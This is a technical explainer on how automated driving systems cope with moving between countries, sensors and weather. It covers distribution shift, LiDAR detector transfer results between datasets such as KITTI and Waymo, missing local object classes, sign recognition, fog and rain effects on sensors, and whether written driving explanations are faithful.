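# Automated driving across countries and road conditions, and how its decisions can be explained

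## How a driving system reaches a decision, and what changes when it moves

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities and provides more than half a million trips a week, according to its September 2026 announcement, *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. The company plans to offer a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 if the Japanese authorities approve it.

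These systems learn much of their driving from recordings made in particular places. Waymo (2026) developed and tested its software over more than 300 million kilometres on public roads in the United States. Since April 2025, drivers from Nihon Kotsu, a Tokyo taxi company, have driven its cars around the city to gather data for adapting the software to local streets. Waymo evidently does not expect its American experience to be enough for Tokyo.

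Researchers call the place where a model's training data was recorded the source, and the place it moves to the target. Vehicles, signs, rules and road layouts differ between the two, so a decision that was right in the source can be wrong in the target. When that happens, people want to know why the car made that decision. Some newer systems generate written explanations, but these may not describe how the software reached the decision.

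### From sensors to steering

A driving system starts with its sensors. Cameras capture colour, lettering and the appearance of objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives six to eight cameras as a typical number, arranged to see all round the car. LiDAR measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching. The system adds readings about the car itself, such as its speed and steering angle.

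Perception turns this stream into objects, lanes, signs and distances. Many designs merge the sensor data into a single view from above, a grid in which each cell describes a patch of ground. Prediction then estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the car's path and speed for the same period, commonly as a list of waypoints, each a position the car should reach at a given time. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake.

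Errors travel down this chain. If perception misses a stop sign, even a perfect planner has no input that would make it brake for the sign. Hu and colleagues add that later stages can amplify a small error from an earlier one. For example, a slightly wrong position for a pedestrian can lead to a wrong forecast of where that pedestrian will walk, and then to a bad choice of the car's path.

### An invented event in Tokyo

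In this invented example, a car whose software was trained in the United States is on trial in Tokyo, with a supervisor in the driver's seat and a passenger in the back. It comes to a junction with a Japanese stop sign, a red inverted triangle with white lettering. An American stop sign is a red octagon, and the American yield sign is an inverted triangle with a white centre and a red border. The car does not slow down for the stop sign. It then brakes hard for a cyclist past the stop line, and nobody is hurt.

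If the car had slowed for the sign, it would have had little need to brake hard for the cyclist. Finding out why it did not slow is harder, and how much an investigator can learn depends on how the engineers built the system.

### Three designs and the record each one leaves

The oldest approach uses separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, traces the field from these modular systems to single networks and then to models that use language. In a modular car, each stage passes information to the next in a format that people chose, such as a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. If the car failed to slow for a stop sign in Tokyo, an investigator could look for the sign in the log. If the sign is missing from the list of objects, perception failed; if it is there, the fault lies in a later stage.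 This works because the planner receives only that list, so anything that influenced its decision must be in it.

A format fixed in advance is clear, but it leaves out whatever its designers did not think to include. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made this complaint in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, saying that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* that engineers can trace the decisions of hand-built systems, but that these systems cope poorly with situations outside their design.

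An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one model that runs from sensor data to path. It learns by imitating recorded drivers or by trial and error in simulation, and nobody specifies what passes between its layers. Our investigator would have the camera images, the path, and a great many unlabelled numbers in between. Hu and colleagues call such models "black boxes". An investigator can still experiment on one, for example by replaying the approach to the junction with an American stop sign pasted over the triangle and checking whether the planned path now includes a stop. But this takes new work after the event, because the log alone does not contain the answer. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that his company once preferred modules because they were much easier to debug, and dropped them because human values proved very difficult to write into code.

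According to Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, in interview remarks reported by Understanding AI, "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so engineers can keep several modules and still train all of them using the error in the final path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial system of this kind. One component quickly fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data. Another, a vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text and answers in text, and it handles rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths, and a separate layer in the car checks each path.

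Engineers can inspect more of this system than of a single opaque network because it produces readable intermediate outputs, namely objects and road-map elements. They can compare the objects with the real scene and test the component that detected them. But the system also passes along embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning was learned in training, and the path may depend on either the readable outputs or the embeddings. A stop sign in the object list therefore shows that the system detected the sign, but not whether the sign influenced the path.

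The newest of the three designs, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and adds text to the planned path it produces. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses images from several cameras over several moments, and the car's recent motion. The model first writes a reasoning trace, a short text that links a driving decision to its causes in the scene. It then plans about six seconds ahead, as 64 waypoints at ten per second. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests.

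In the Tokyo case, such a car might have logged a sentence such as "braking for a cyclist ahead." Neither of the other designs offers such a sentence, but the car's path does not have to follow from it. *Alpamayo-R1* treats images, motion, reasoning and path as one sequence in which each part depends on all the parts before it, so the path depends directly on the images as well as on the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the path generator starts with random noise and refines it in steps into values for acceleration and curvature. At every layer, the generator draws on the VLM's stored internal state, which covers the images and the prompt as well as the written words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the direction given in such a model's text does not reliably predict where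 its path goes.

Hu and colleagues describe dual-system VLAs, in which a VLM reasons slowly and passes its conclusion to a separate, faster planner. When that conclusion is a written decision, the text is one of the planner's inputs, so the log is better evidence of what information the planner had.

### Three ways the data can change

Each of these designs relies on the target resembling the source. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. To state it exactly, let $x$ be the scene as the sensors record it and $y$ the correct output for that scene, which might be an object's type or an action such as stopping at the line. A shift has occurred when the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ differs between source and target. That distribution factors in two ways,

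$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the standard types of shift each change one factor while holding its partner fixed. The definitions below follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, snow may cover the road, or traffic may include a type of small van that was absent from the training data. The van is still an obstacle and the right response to it is the same, but the model has had little training on images like these. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names lighting and weather as causes of this shift on the road.

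In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. For example, the target city may have many more motorcycles than the home city, though each motorcycle looks the same as it would at home. These frequencies matter when the image is ambiguous. Suppose motorcycles are three times as likely as bicycles to produce a certain distant blur. Bayes' rule gives a 25% chance that the blur is a motorcycle if one in ten two-wheelers is a motorcycle, and an 87.5% chance if seven in ten are. A model that still uses the old frequencies will plan for a slow bicycle when the blur is probably a fast motorcycle. Label shift can also affect steering. In a driving dataset from the education company Udacity, most steering angles are near zero because most driving is straight. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) created a label shift from this dataset by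 removing much of the straight driving from the test set and adding sharp turns.

In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, a car is waiting at a red light to turn right, and the road is clear. The correct output is to go where the law permits a right turn on red after a full stop, and to wait where the law forbids it, even if the junction looks exactly the same. More recordings from the source cannot fix this, because they all follow the source's rule.

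The Tokyo stop sign can be a case of either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what the network extracts from the image. If the network detects the full design, a solid red triangle with Japanese lettering, the shift is covariate, because that design means stop wherever it appears but is almost never in American recordings. If the network has learned only a rough feature, such as "triangle, point down, with red on it", the shift is one of concept, because that feature means yield in the United States and stop in Japan. In the first case the network needs examples of the new sign, whereas in the second it needs either a finer feature or information about which country it is in.

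Ullrich and colleagues doubt that sorting shifts by type helps much in practice. Real moves tend to change everything at once, and they argue that recognising a shift matters more than determining its type. That is sensible advice for a car that must decide within seconds whether to carry on. It is less convincing for the engineers who prepare the move, because in a pure concept shift the inputs look exactly as they did before, and a monitor that watches only the inputs will miss it. Ullrich and colleagues also see a limit to what one general model can do, because cautious, reactive driving may work well among cautious drivers and badly among assertive ones. Some differences therefore call for different behaviour, and Ullrich and colleagues place the natural boundary for such adaptation at national borders.

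A car's data can shift even when it stays in one country. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared successive periods of real road testing and found more U-turns after a change of route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the test car slow down at the same spots. These changes distort comparisons of the car's performance between periods. After a statistical correction, the estimates for two later periods were within 1% of the true values.

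### The conditions a system is built for

Developers usually design a driving system to work only within an operational design domain, which is a defined set of places, roads, weather conditions and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, and notes that the domain can also require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. Domains vary widely in size. Standardland's *ODD* gives as examples a feature for slow traffic on freeways in fair weather, and a vehicle that stays within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain is unlimited only at level 5, the top of the SAE scale, as iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* explains in its summary of the international standard on the subject.

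Under safety guidance from the University of York, developers who define a domain should also show that the vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a human or by other means.

The domain is the developer's written statement, and it can differ from the training distribution, which depends on the data. Suppose the developer of the Tokyo car had written "city streets, dry weather, daylight, up to 50 km/h". The junction met all of those conditions, so the car had no breach to detect and no reason to hand over control, although its software had not been trained on the sign in front of it. Regulators have begun to address this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which records a proposal for United Nations guidance, says that a new area with familiar conditions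 may need no change to the domain, and treats an area with different traffic laws or behaviour as a separate case.

### Measuring a planned path

Researchers who move a planner to a new city need some measure of how much worse it has become. The usual one is displacement error, the distance in metres between two paths. They take the path that the model planned and the path that a human driver actually took from the same starting point, and compare the positions at each moment. With $N$ waypoints, planned positions $\hat p_i$ and recorded positions $p_i$, the average and final errors are

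$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat p_i - p_i\rVert, \qquad \text{final} = \lVert \hat p_N - p_N\rVert .$$

*Alpamayo-R1* uses 64 waypoints at ten per second, which cover 6.4 seconds. On the approach to the Tokyo sign, a human driver travelling at 8 metres per second starts braking evenly 16 metres from the line, stops at the line after four seconds and waits. If a model using the same waypoints plans to continue at 8 metres per second, its average error is about 13 metres and its final error about 35 metres, which is too large to overlook.

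Smaller errors can matter just as much while barely changing the average. For example, a human driver might wait at the line for the last two seconds while a cyclist passes. One plan matches the driver as far as the line, then creeps forward at one metre per second into the cyclist's path, for an average error of 0.33 metres. Another plan falls gradually behind the driver and waits safely one metre short of the line, for an average error of 0.66 metres. The dangerous plan is twice as good by average error, but the final errors, 2 metres and 1 metre, reverse the ranking. Displacement error measures how close a plan is to what one driver did on one occasion, and doesn't account for the law or where the cyclist was.

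### Two people who want a reason

After the event in Tokyo, the passenger and the regulator both ask for an explanation. The passenger has just felt the car brake hard and wants to know what happened and whether to worry about the rest of the ride. The regulator must decide whether the trial may continue, and wants to know why the car did not slow for the sign and whether every car with the same software would do the same at the next sign.

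An explanation of a decision is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is true of the system, and faithful if it names what actually produced the decision.

"The car braked because a cyclist was in the way" would probably satisfy the passenger, and it may well be a faithful explanation of the braking, but it doesn't mention the triangular stop sign. If the car had added that it kept its speed because the junction looked clear, the passenger might have found that convincing too. But if the software had never recognised the triangle as a stop sign, that explanation would have led the regulator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

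## Why object detectors trained in one country misjudge another country's roads

If the Tokyo car never recognised the stop sign, the fault began in perception. The most thorough measurements of how perception fails abroad are for a different task, drawing a three-dimensional box around each vehicle in LiDAR data. The planner uses these boxes to determine where each vehicle is and how much room it takes up.

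### From a cloud of points to a scored box

A LiDAR scan is an unordered list of points, each with three coordinates and an intensity (the strength of the reflected light). Most detectors first sort the points into voxels, small blocks of space, perhaps 10 by 10 by 15 centimetres. A neural network turns the points in each voxel into numbers, combines neighbouring voxels and produces a map of the scene from above. At each position on the map, many detectors place an anchor, a template box about the size of an average car in the training data, and the network predicts how far to shift, stretch and turn it. For each object, the detector outputs a box with a centre, length, width, height and heading, a class such as "car", and a confidence score.

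The laser reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the network has to estimate where the far side is. That estimate depends on the cars in its training data.

Researchers score a predicted box $A$ against the true box $B$ by intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{vol}(A\cap B)}{\text{vol}(A\cup B)}.$$

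Suppose a detector trained on small cars draws a box of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres, and the box lies wholly inside a true vehicle of 5.0 × 1.9 × 1.8 metres. The shared volume is the whole predicted box, 9.36 cubic metres, and the combined volume is the vehicle, 17.1 cubic metres. Dividing the first by the second gives an IoU of about 0.55. The usual threshold for cars is 0.7, so the vehicle counts as missed even though the detector put a box in the right place. At that threshold, a box inside the true one fails even if it is only 12% too small in each dimension.

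To score a detector on a whole dataset, researchers rank its predictions by confidence and work down the list. Precision $p$ is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall $r$ is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over fixed levels of recall, commonly forty:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40}\max_{r\,\ge\,k/40}p(r).$$

Papers usually give a detector's score as a number out of 100. Drawing a box too small around a car lowers the score twice, because the box counts as a false detection and the car counts as missed.

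### German cars and American cars

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, made the first systematic comparison across countries. They converted five datasets to one format, trained two LiDAR detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each dataset, and tested them on all five. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, in daylight and clear weather. Argoverse comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, Lyft from Palo Alto, Waymo from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. The table gives PointRCNN's AP, at a threshold of 0.7, for cars that are within 70 metres and not heavily obscured by other objects.

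| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | **68.9** | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | **44.2** | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | **21.2** | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | **65.5** | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | **67.9** |

The detector trained in Germany scores 68.9 on German data but only 12.3 on Waymo, and the drop is about as bad in the other direction. Scores fall far less between Lyft and Waymo, which both include Californian streets.

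A detector can score low because it misses cars or because it draws inaccurate boxes around them. To tell which, Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap (IoU) required between predicted and true boxes on KITTI. Below an IoU of about 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere scored about as well as those trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars. The researchers then gave each roughly correct box the true size of its car, without changing its position on the ground or its heading. The score for training on KITTI and testing on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0, and the score for training on Waymo and testing on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6.

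In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the average car measures 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. A box the size of the average KITTI car, placed perfectly inside the average Waymo car, has an IoU of 0.53. For the average cars in the other three datasets, the IoU is between 0.61 and 0.65, so a KITTI-sized box fails on all four datasets from outside Germany. The average cars in any two of those four datasets have an IoU above 0.8. Car size can therefore explain why detectors fail when moved to or from KITTI, but not why a detector trained on Waymo scores only 13.7 on nuScenes.

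Some of the loss comes from labelling conventions. Waymo's annotators put all kinds of vehicle in one class, which the experiment treats as "car". A detector trained on their labels will therefore call a lorry a car and score lower on any dataset that separates the two. Argoverse's annotators counted Ford F-Series pick-ups as cars, while nuScenes annotators counted some as trucks.

### Correcting the size

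The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, statistical normalisation, edits the training data. They first take the difference between the mean height, width and length of cars in the target $T$ and the source $S$:

$$\Delta=(h_T-h_S,\; w_T-w_S,\; l_T-l_S).$$

One way to adapt a detector to another country is to resize the cars in its training data. The method takes the difference in average car size between the source and target datasets and adds it to the box around every labelled car in the source recordings. From KITTI, recorded in Germany, to Waymo, recorded in the United States, the difference is 26 centimetres in height, 49 in width and 91 in length. The laser points inside each old box are stretched to fit the new one, and the existing detector is trained further on the edited scenes, which still show German streets but now contain cars of American size. The method needs the average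 height, width and length of cars in the target dataset, but no labelled scenes from it.

For comparison, the researchers also tried further training on just ten labelled scenes from the target. These are the scores for the same category of cars as before:

| Move | No correction | Statistical normalisation | Ten labelled target scenes | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
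| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| KITTI to Lyft | 33.7 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| KITTI to Waymo | 12.3 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 31.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 68.9 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 10.7 | 31.0 | 45.5 | 68.9 |
| Lyft to KITTI | 34.3 | 57.9 | 56.2 | 68.9 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |

Statistical normalisation, which uses three average car dimensions, recovers two thirds of the loss when a detector trained on KITTI is tested on Waymo. A simpler correction adds the average size difference, $\Delta$, to the predicted boxes without further training. This often made results worse, and the score from Waymo to KITTI fell from 13.2 to 3.7. The detector already shrinks its boxes a little for smaller cars, so adding the full correction overshoots. Between American datasets, where car sizes are similar, statistical normalisation brought smaller gains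 and sometimes a loss.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could take average car sizes from vehicle registrations or sales. When they tried this with sales figures, a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo scored only 22.9, which is less encouraging than their main result. Cars sold in the United States were about 14 centimetres wider than cars sold in Germany, while Waymo's boxes are 49 centimetres wider than KITTI's. The cars on the road in each place may differ from recent sales, but a gap that large suggests that annotators also drew their boxes differently. If so, the apparent difference between countries is partly a difference between labelling teams.

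### Separating the country from the sensor

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that KITTI combines German streets with a 64-beam LiDAR, while nuScenes combines American and Singaporean streets with a 32-beam one. Moving a detector from one dataset to the other therefore changes both the place and the sensor. The average car returned 1,356 laser points in Waymo's recordings and 86 in nuScenes. This difference probably explains why the detector trained on nuScenes scores better on Waymo than on nuScenes in the first table. Wang and colleagues infer that a good sensor matters more in testing than in training.

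In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar (2024) set out to study the effects of location, sensor and weather separately, using nine detectors and six pairs of source and target datasets. The location results support Wang and colleagues. The SECOND detector, trained on Waymo, scored 16.4 for cars on KITTI with its original anchor and 66.8 with a smaller one, without retraining. On nuScenes, where cars are close in size to Waymo's, the same adjustment raised its score only from 18.7 to 21.3. Eskandar chose the anchors using labelled target data, so these scores show what the detector could do with the right anchor rather than what a developer would get without labels. The best anchor was smaller than the training one even when the target's cars were larger, which cannot be explained simply by matching the anchor to the size of local cars.

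To isolate the sensor's effect, Eskandar removed beams from KITTI's own scans, which kept the streets and cars identical. A detector called PV-RCNN, trained on all 64 beams, scored 77.6 for cars on scans with 32 beams and 54.1 on scans with 16. When Eskandar also removed beams at random during training, the scores rose to 82.7 and 71.6, about the same as for detectors trained on the thinner scans. The test favoured this technique because training and testing thinned the scans in the same way. For a detector trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, where the sensor also spreads its beams over a different range of vertical angles, the technique raised the score only from 20.4 to 24.0. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 37.9.

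The choice of network mattered less. The detectors that transferred best on average combined a transformer, which relates distant parts of the scene to each other, with features of individual points. The best of them averaged 41.3 for cars over the six moves, compared with 38.9 for PV-RCNN, which uses convolutions over neighbouring voxels. PV-RCNN was slightly better for pedestrians.

Eskandar's test on rainy recordings from Kirkland, in Washington State, produced the most surprising of the four results. Detectors trained on Waymo's clear-weather data did as well as those trained on Kirkland's rainy data, or better, especially for pedestrians. Training on both kinds of data did not help. Eskandar concludes that rainy scans are hard to learn from, and that unfamiliarity is not the main difficulty. Waymo's larger training set may be part of the reason, since it has about 2.2 million labelled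 pedestrians and Kirkland's has 21,000.

Newer work complicates the explanation from car size. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, argue that detectors depend too heavily on the absolute coordinates of points, which vary with how each dataset sets up its sensor and coordinate system. They replaced the coordinates with a description of local shape. For the $N$ points $p_i$ in a voxel, with mean $\mu$, the main ingredient is the covariance

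$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu)(p_i-\mu)^{\top},$$

which records how the points spread out but not where the voxel is. A detector trained only on Waymo then rose from 19.3 to 78.8 for cars on KITTI, with no target data and no size averages. The visible points evidently contain enough information to size a German car fairly well. The wrong sizes that Wang and colleagues found may therefore owe as much to the way detectors encode their input as to a lack of small cars in training.

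The same change barely helped on nuScenes (20.1 against 19.1). In that dataset, 94% of occupied voxels contain only one or two points, too few to compute a useful covariance.

Intensity readings also differ between devices. In *MUSDA* (2026), a detector moved from nuScenes to Waymo scored 25.8 for cars. The car score rose to 34.2 once the researchers had aligned the two coordinate systems, and to 44.0 once they had also discarded intensity. The pedestrian score fell from 17.3 to 12.2 over the same steps. These scores all use a looser threshold of 0.5.

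An ideal experiment would record the same scene with two sensors at once. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that no existing dataset had recorded the same scenes from two types of vehicle, so it uses a simulator to record identical traffic with two sets of cameras.

### How much of the gap remains

Researchers often express progress as the closed gap, the share of the loss that a method recovers:

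$$\text{closed gap}=\frac{\text{AP}_{\text{adapted}}-\text{AP}_{\text{source only}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{trained on target}}-\text{AP}_{\text{source only}}}.$$

*Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports scores for a method that uses unlabelled recordings from the target dataset. A detector trained on the source dataset draws boxes on the target's scans, and these boxes serve as labels for training a second copy of the detector. During training, the method also links the laser data for each object to a camera image and a written description, which vary less between datasets than laser points do. The scores below are for cars, using the PV-RCNN detector.

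| Move | Source only | Statistical normalisation | 2025 method | Trained on target | Gap closed by 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI | 37.2 | 49.5 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 90% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 22.0 | 63.6 | 72.7 | 82.5 | 84% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 21.5 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 38.6 | 32% |

With two other detectors, the method closed between 75% and 93% of the gap on KITTI and between 42% and 49% on nuScenes. Finding cars in Germany with a detector trained on American data is close to solved on this benchmark, provided unlabelled German recordings are available. On nuScenes, where the sensor is much sparser, more than half of the loss remains. Statistical normalisation is also less dependable than the original study implied. When PointPillars, one of the other detectors, was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, normalisation lowered its score from 11.5 to 6.4.

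Self-training of this kind has drawbacks that the closed gap does not show. In *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined how an earlier method, ST3D, adapted a detector from Waymo to KITTI. In one trial with a quarter of the KITTI scans, the score for easy cars varied between 27.9 and 60.9 depending on when training stopped. Choosing the best stopping point requires KITTI labels, which the method is supposed to do without. The adapted detector also got worse on Waymo, so a company operating in both countries would need a separate version for each, or training that accounts for both.

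Results for several classes together are weaker. Malić and colleagues trained one detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, the Chinese dataset ONCE. Averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 37.8, while a standard detector trained on ONCE scored 60.2. In October 2026, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* still described building a single model that works reliably across different sensors as "largely unsolved".

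### Objects and signs missing from the training labels

All of these scores concern objects that annotators labelled in both places. Datasets use different classes, so researchers usually reduce them to the shared ones before testing. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), for example, maps KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to a common set of ten classes. Such a test leaves out any object that exists only in the target, however often a car would meet it.

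*IDD* (2018), which introduced the India Driving Dataset, tested a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of images mostly from German cities. The model assigns a class to every pixel, and its average IoU on Cityscapes was 70%. On Indian images, it often marked flat ground beside the road as road, even where the ground was not safe to drive on. Cityscapes streets have clear edges, usually with a pavement or barrier on each side, whereas mud or dirt can hide the edge of an Indian road. If lane markings are also missing, the planner has one less guide to where it should drive.

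The Indian dataset has 10,000 images from 182 drives, with 34 classes, according to *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (2021). *IDD-3D* (2022) added LiDAR and lists auto-rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis), hand carts, concrete mixers and animals among the road users and objects its cars encountered. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) provides 1.8 million bounding boxes in 14 vehicle classes for fixed traffic cameras in Bengaluru, with separate classes for auto-rickshaws and tempo-travellers (a type of minibus).

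A classifier with a fixed list has no correct answer for an object outside the list. Many classifiers compute a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to one. If an auto-rickshaw scores 2 for car, 1 for motorcycle, 0 for background and −1 for pedestrian, the classifier gives a 64% probability of a car. If every score were five points lower because the object resembled nothing in training, the probability would still be 64%, since only the differences between scores affect it. Some detectors score each class separately and can reject them all, but then they draw no box. According to *ALOOD* (2026), a detector trained without animals may label a deer as something else or fail to detect it.

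The two errors have different consequences. If the detector labels an auto-rickshaw as a car, the vehicle will still avoid it, but may predict its path poorly because auto-rickshaws move differently from cars. When the detector classifies a cow as background, the planner receives no information about the cow.

Adding local classes requires local labels, and new classes are harder to learn than familiar ones. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts in 3D LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) took networks trained on one dataset, froze them, and trained only a final classifier on another. Accuracy was lower for new classes, and for classes made by splitting an old one, than for unchanged classes. Another approach is to compare objects with words instead of a fixed list of classes. *ALOOD* matches the laser features of each detected object to text, so it can recognise classes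 absent from training, but it cannot help with objects the detector missed. *WildDet3D* (2026) detects objects that a user names in a prompt. On Argoverse 2, a dataset it had not trained on, it scored 40.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of detection quality, compared with 23.8 for an earlier system.

Models that recognise traffic signs also often do badly outside the region they were trained in, even on signs with the same meaning, because the design, lettering and surroundings change. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier datasets, most from a single country. A widely used German dataset has 43 categories of sign, a Chinese one 127 and a Slovenian one 200. An earlier benchmark merged ten datasets but kept only 46 common categories, which left many regional signs untested. Zhao, Qi and colleagues assembled more than a million images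 in 454 categories. To test transfer, they trained models without the target dataset and, if it came from one region, without any other images from that region. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was among the strongest performers.

The Tokyo stop sign is one of the easier cases because an American classifier already has a "stop" category. For a sign with no American counterpart, the developer has to add a new category before training examples can help. Even if a model identifies a sign correctly, it may not account for the local rule behind it.

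## Weather, light and road surface, and how a system detects unfamiliar conditions

A detector that recognises every Japanese stop sign on a dry afternoon can still miss one at sunset, when the sun is low behind the sign. Weather, light and the road surface can change within a single trip, and they cause two kinds of failure. The sensors may not capture the information about an object, or they may capture it but the model has not learned what the object looks like in those conditions.

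More training data helps when a model hasn't learned how something looks in certain conditions, but not when the sensors fail to capture the information it needs. Let $x$ be the scene as the sensors record it and $y$ the correct output. If glare turns part of an image pure white, an empty road and a road with a pedestrian behind the glare produce the same $x$. $P(y\mid x)$ is then split between two answers, and more training can't determine which is right. At night, a pedestrian may appear as a dark shape with two bright reflective stripes. A person looking at the image would recognize the pedestrian, and a model trained only on daylight images could learn to do so from night images.

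Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from missing information and epistemic when it comes from too little learning. Real weather usually causes both. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) cites this finding for snow, from a Canadian dataset that pairs snowy recordings with clear ones. Information that one sensor has lost may still be available from another sensor, or from the same sensor's data a moment earlier.

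### How each sensor loses the scene

Cameras depend on light from other sources, while LiDAR and radar send out their own signals and measure what comes back. The same conditions therefore affect them differently.

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur part of the view; wet roads mirror lights and hide markings | Drops return false points and weaken other returns | Some clutter and signal loss |
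| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | False returns near the sensor; distant objects vanish | Very little effect |
| Snow | Settled snow hides markings and road edges | Flakes return false points and block objects | Small effect unless snow covers the sensor |
| Darkness | Dim, noisy image | No loss | No loss |
| Low sun | Pixels reach their maximum and lose all detail | Sunlight adds background noise | No loss |
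| Standing water | The surface mirrors its surroundings and hides markings | The beam bounces away, leaving a gap | The signal mostly bounces away |

In fog, a standard model gives the brightness of a camera pixel as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where $J$ is the brightness the object would have in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance, and $\beta$ the fog's density. As $d$ grows, the fog's own brightness replaces the object's. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, defines visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, and sets its dense fog at about 50 metres. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the background by 40 of a camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air. At 50 metres in this fog the difference is two levels, which image noise can easily hide.

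LiDAR fares worse because its light crosses the fog twice. For an object at range $R$, the received power follows

$$P_{\text{rec}} \propto P_{\text{emit}}\,e^{-2\alpha R}.$$

If the fog weakens laser light as quickly as it weakens visible contrast, the attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ is about 0.06 per metre in the dense fog. A car 25 metres away then returns 5% of the signal it would return in clear air, and a car 50 metres away returns 0.25%. Droplets near the sensor also scatter light back to it. When their signal is stronger than the object's, the LiDAR records a point in mid-air and misses the object behind it.

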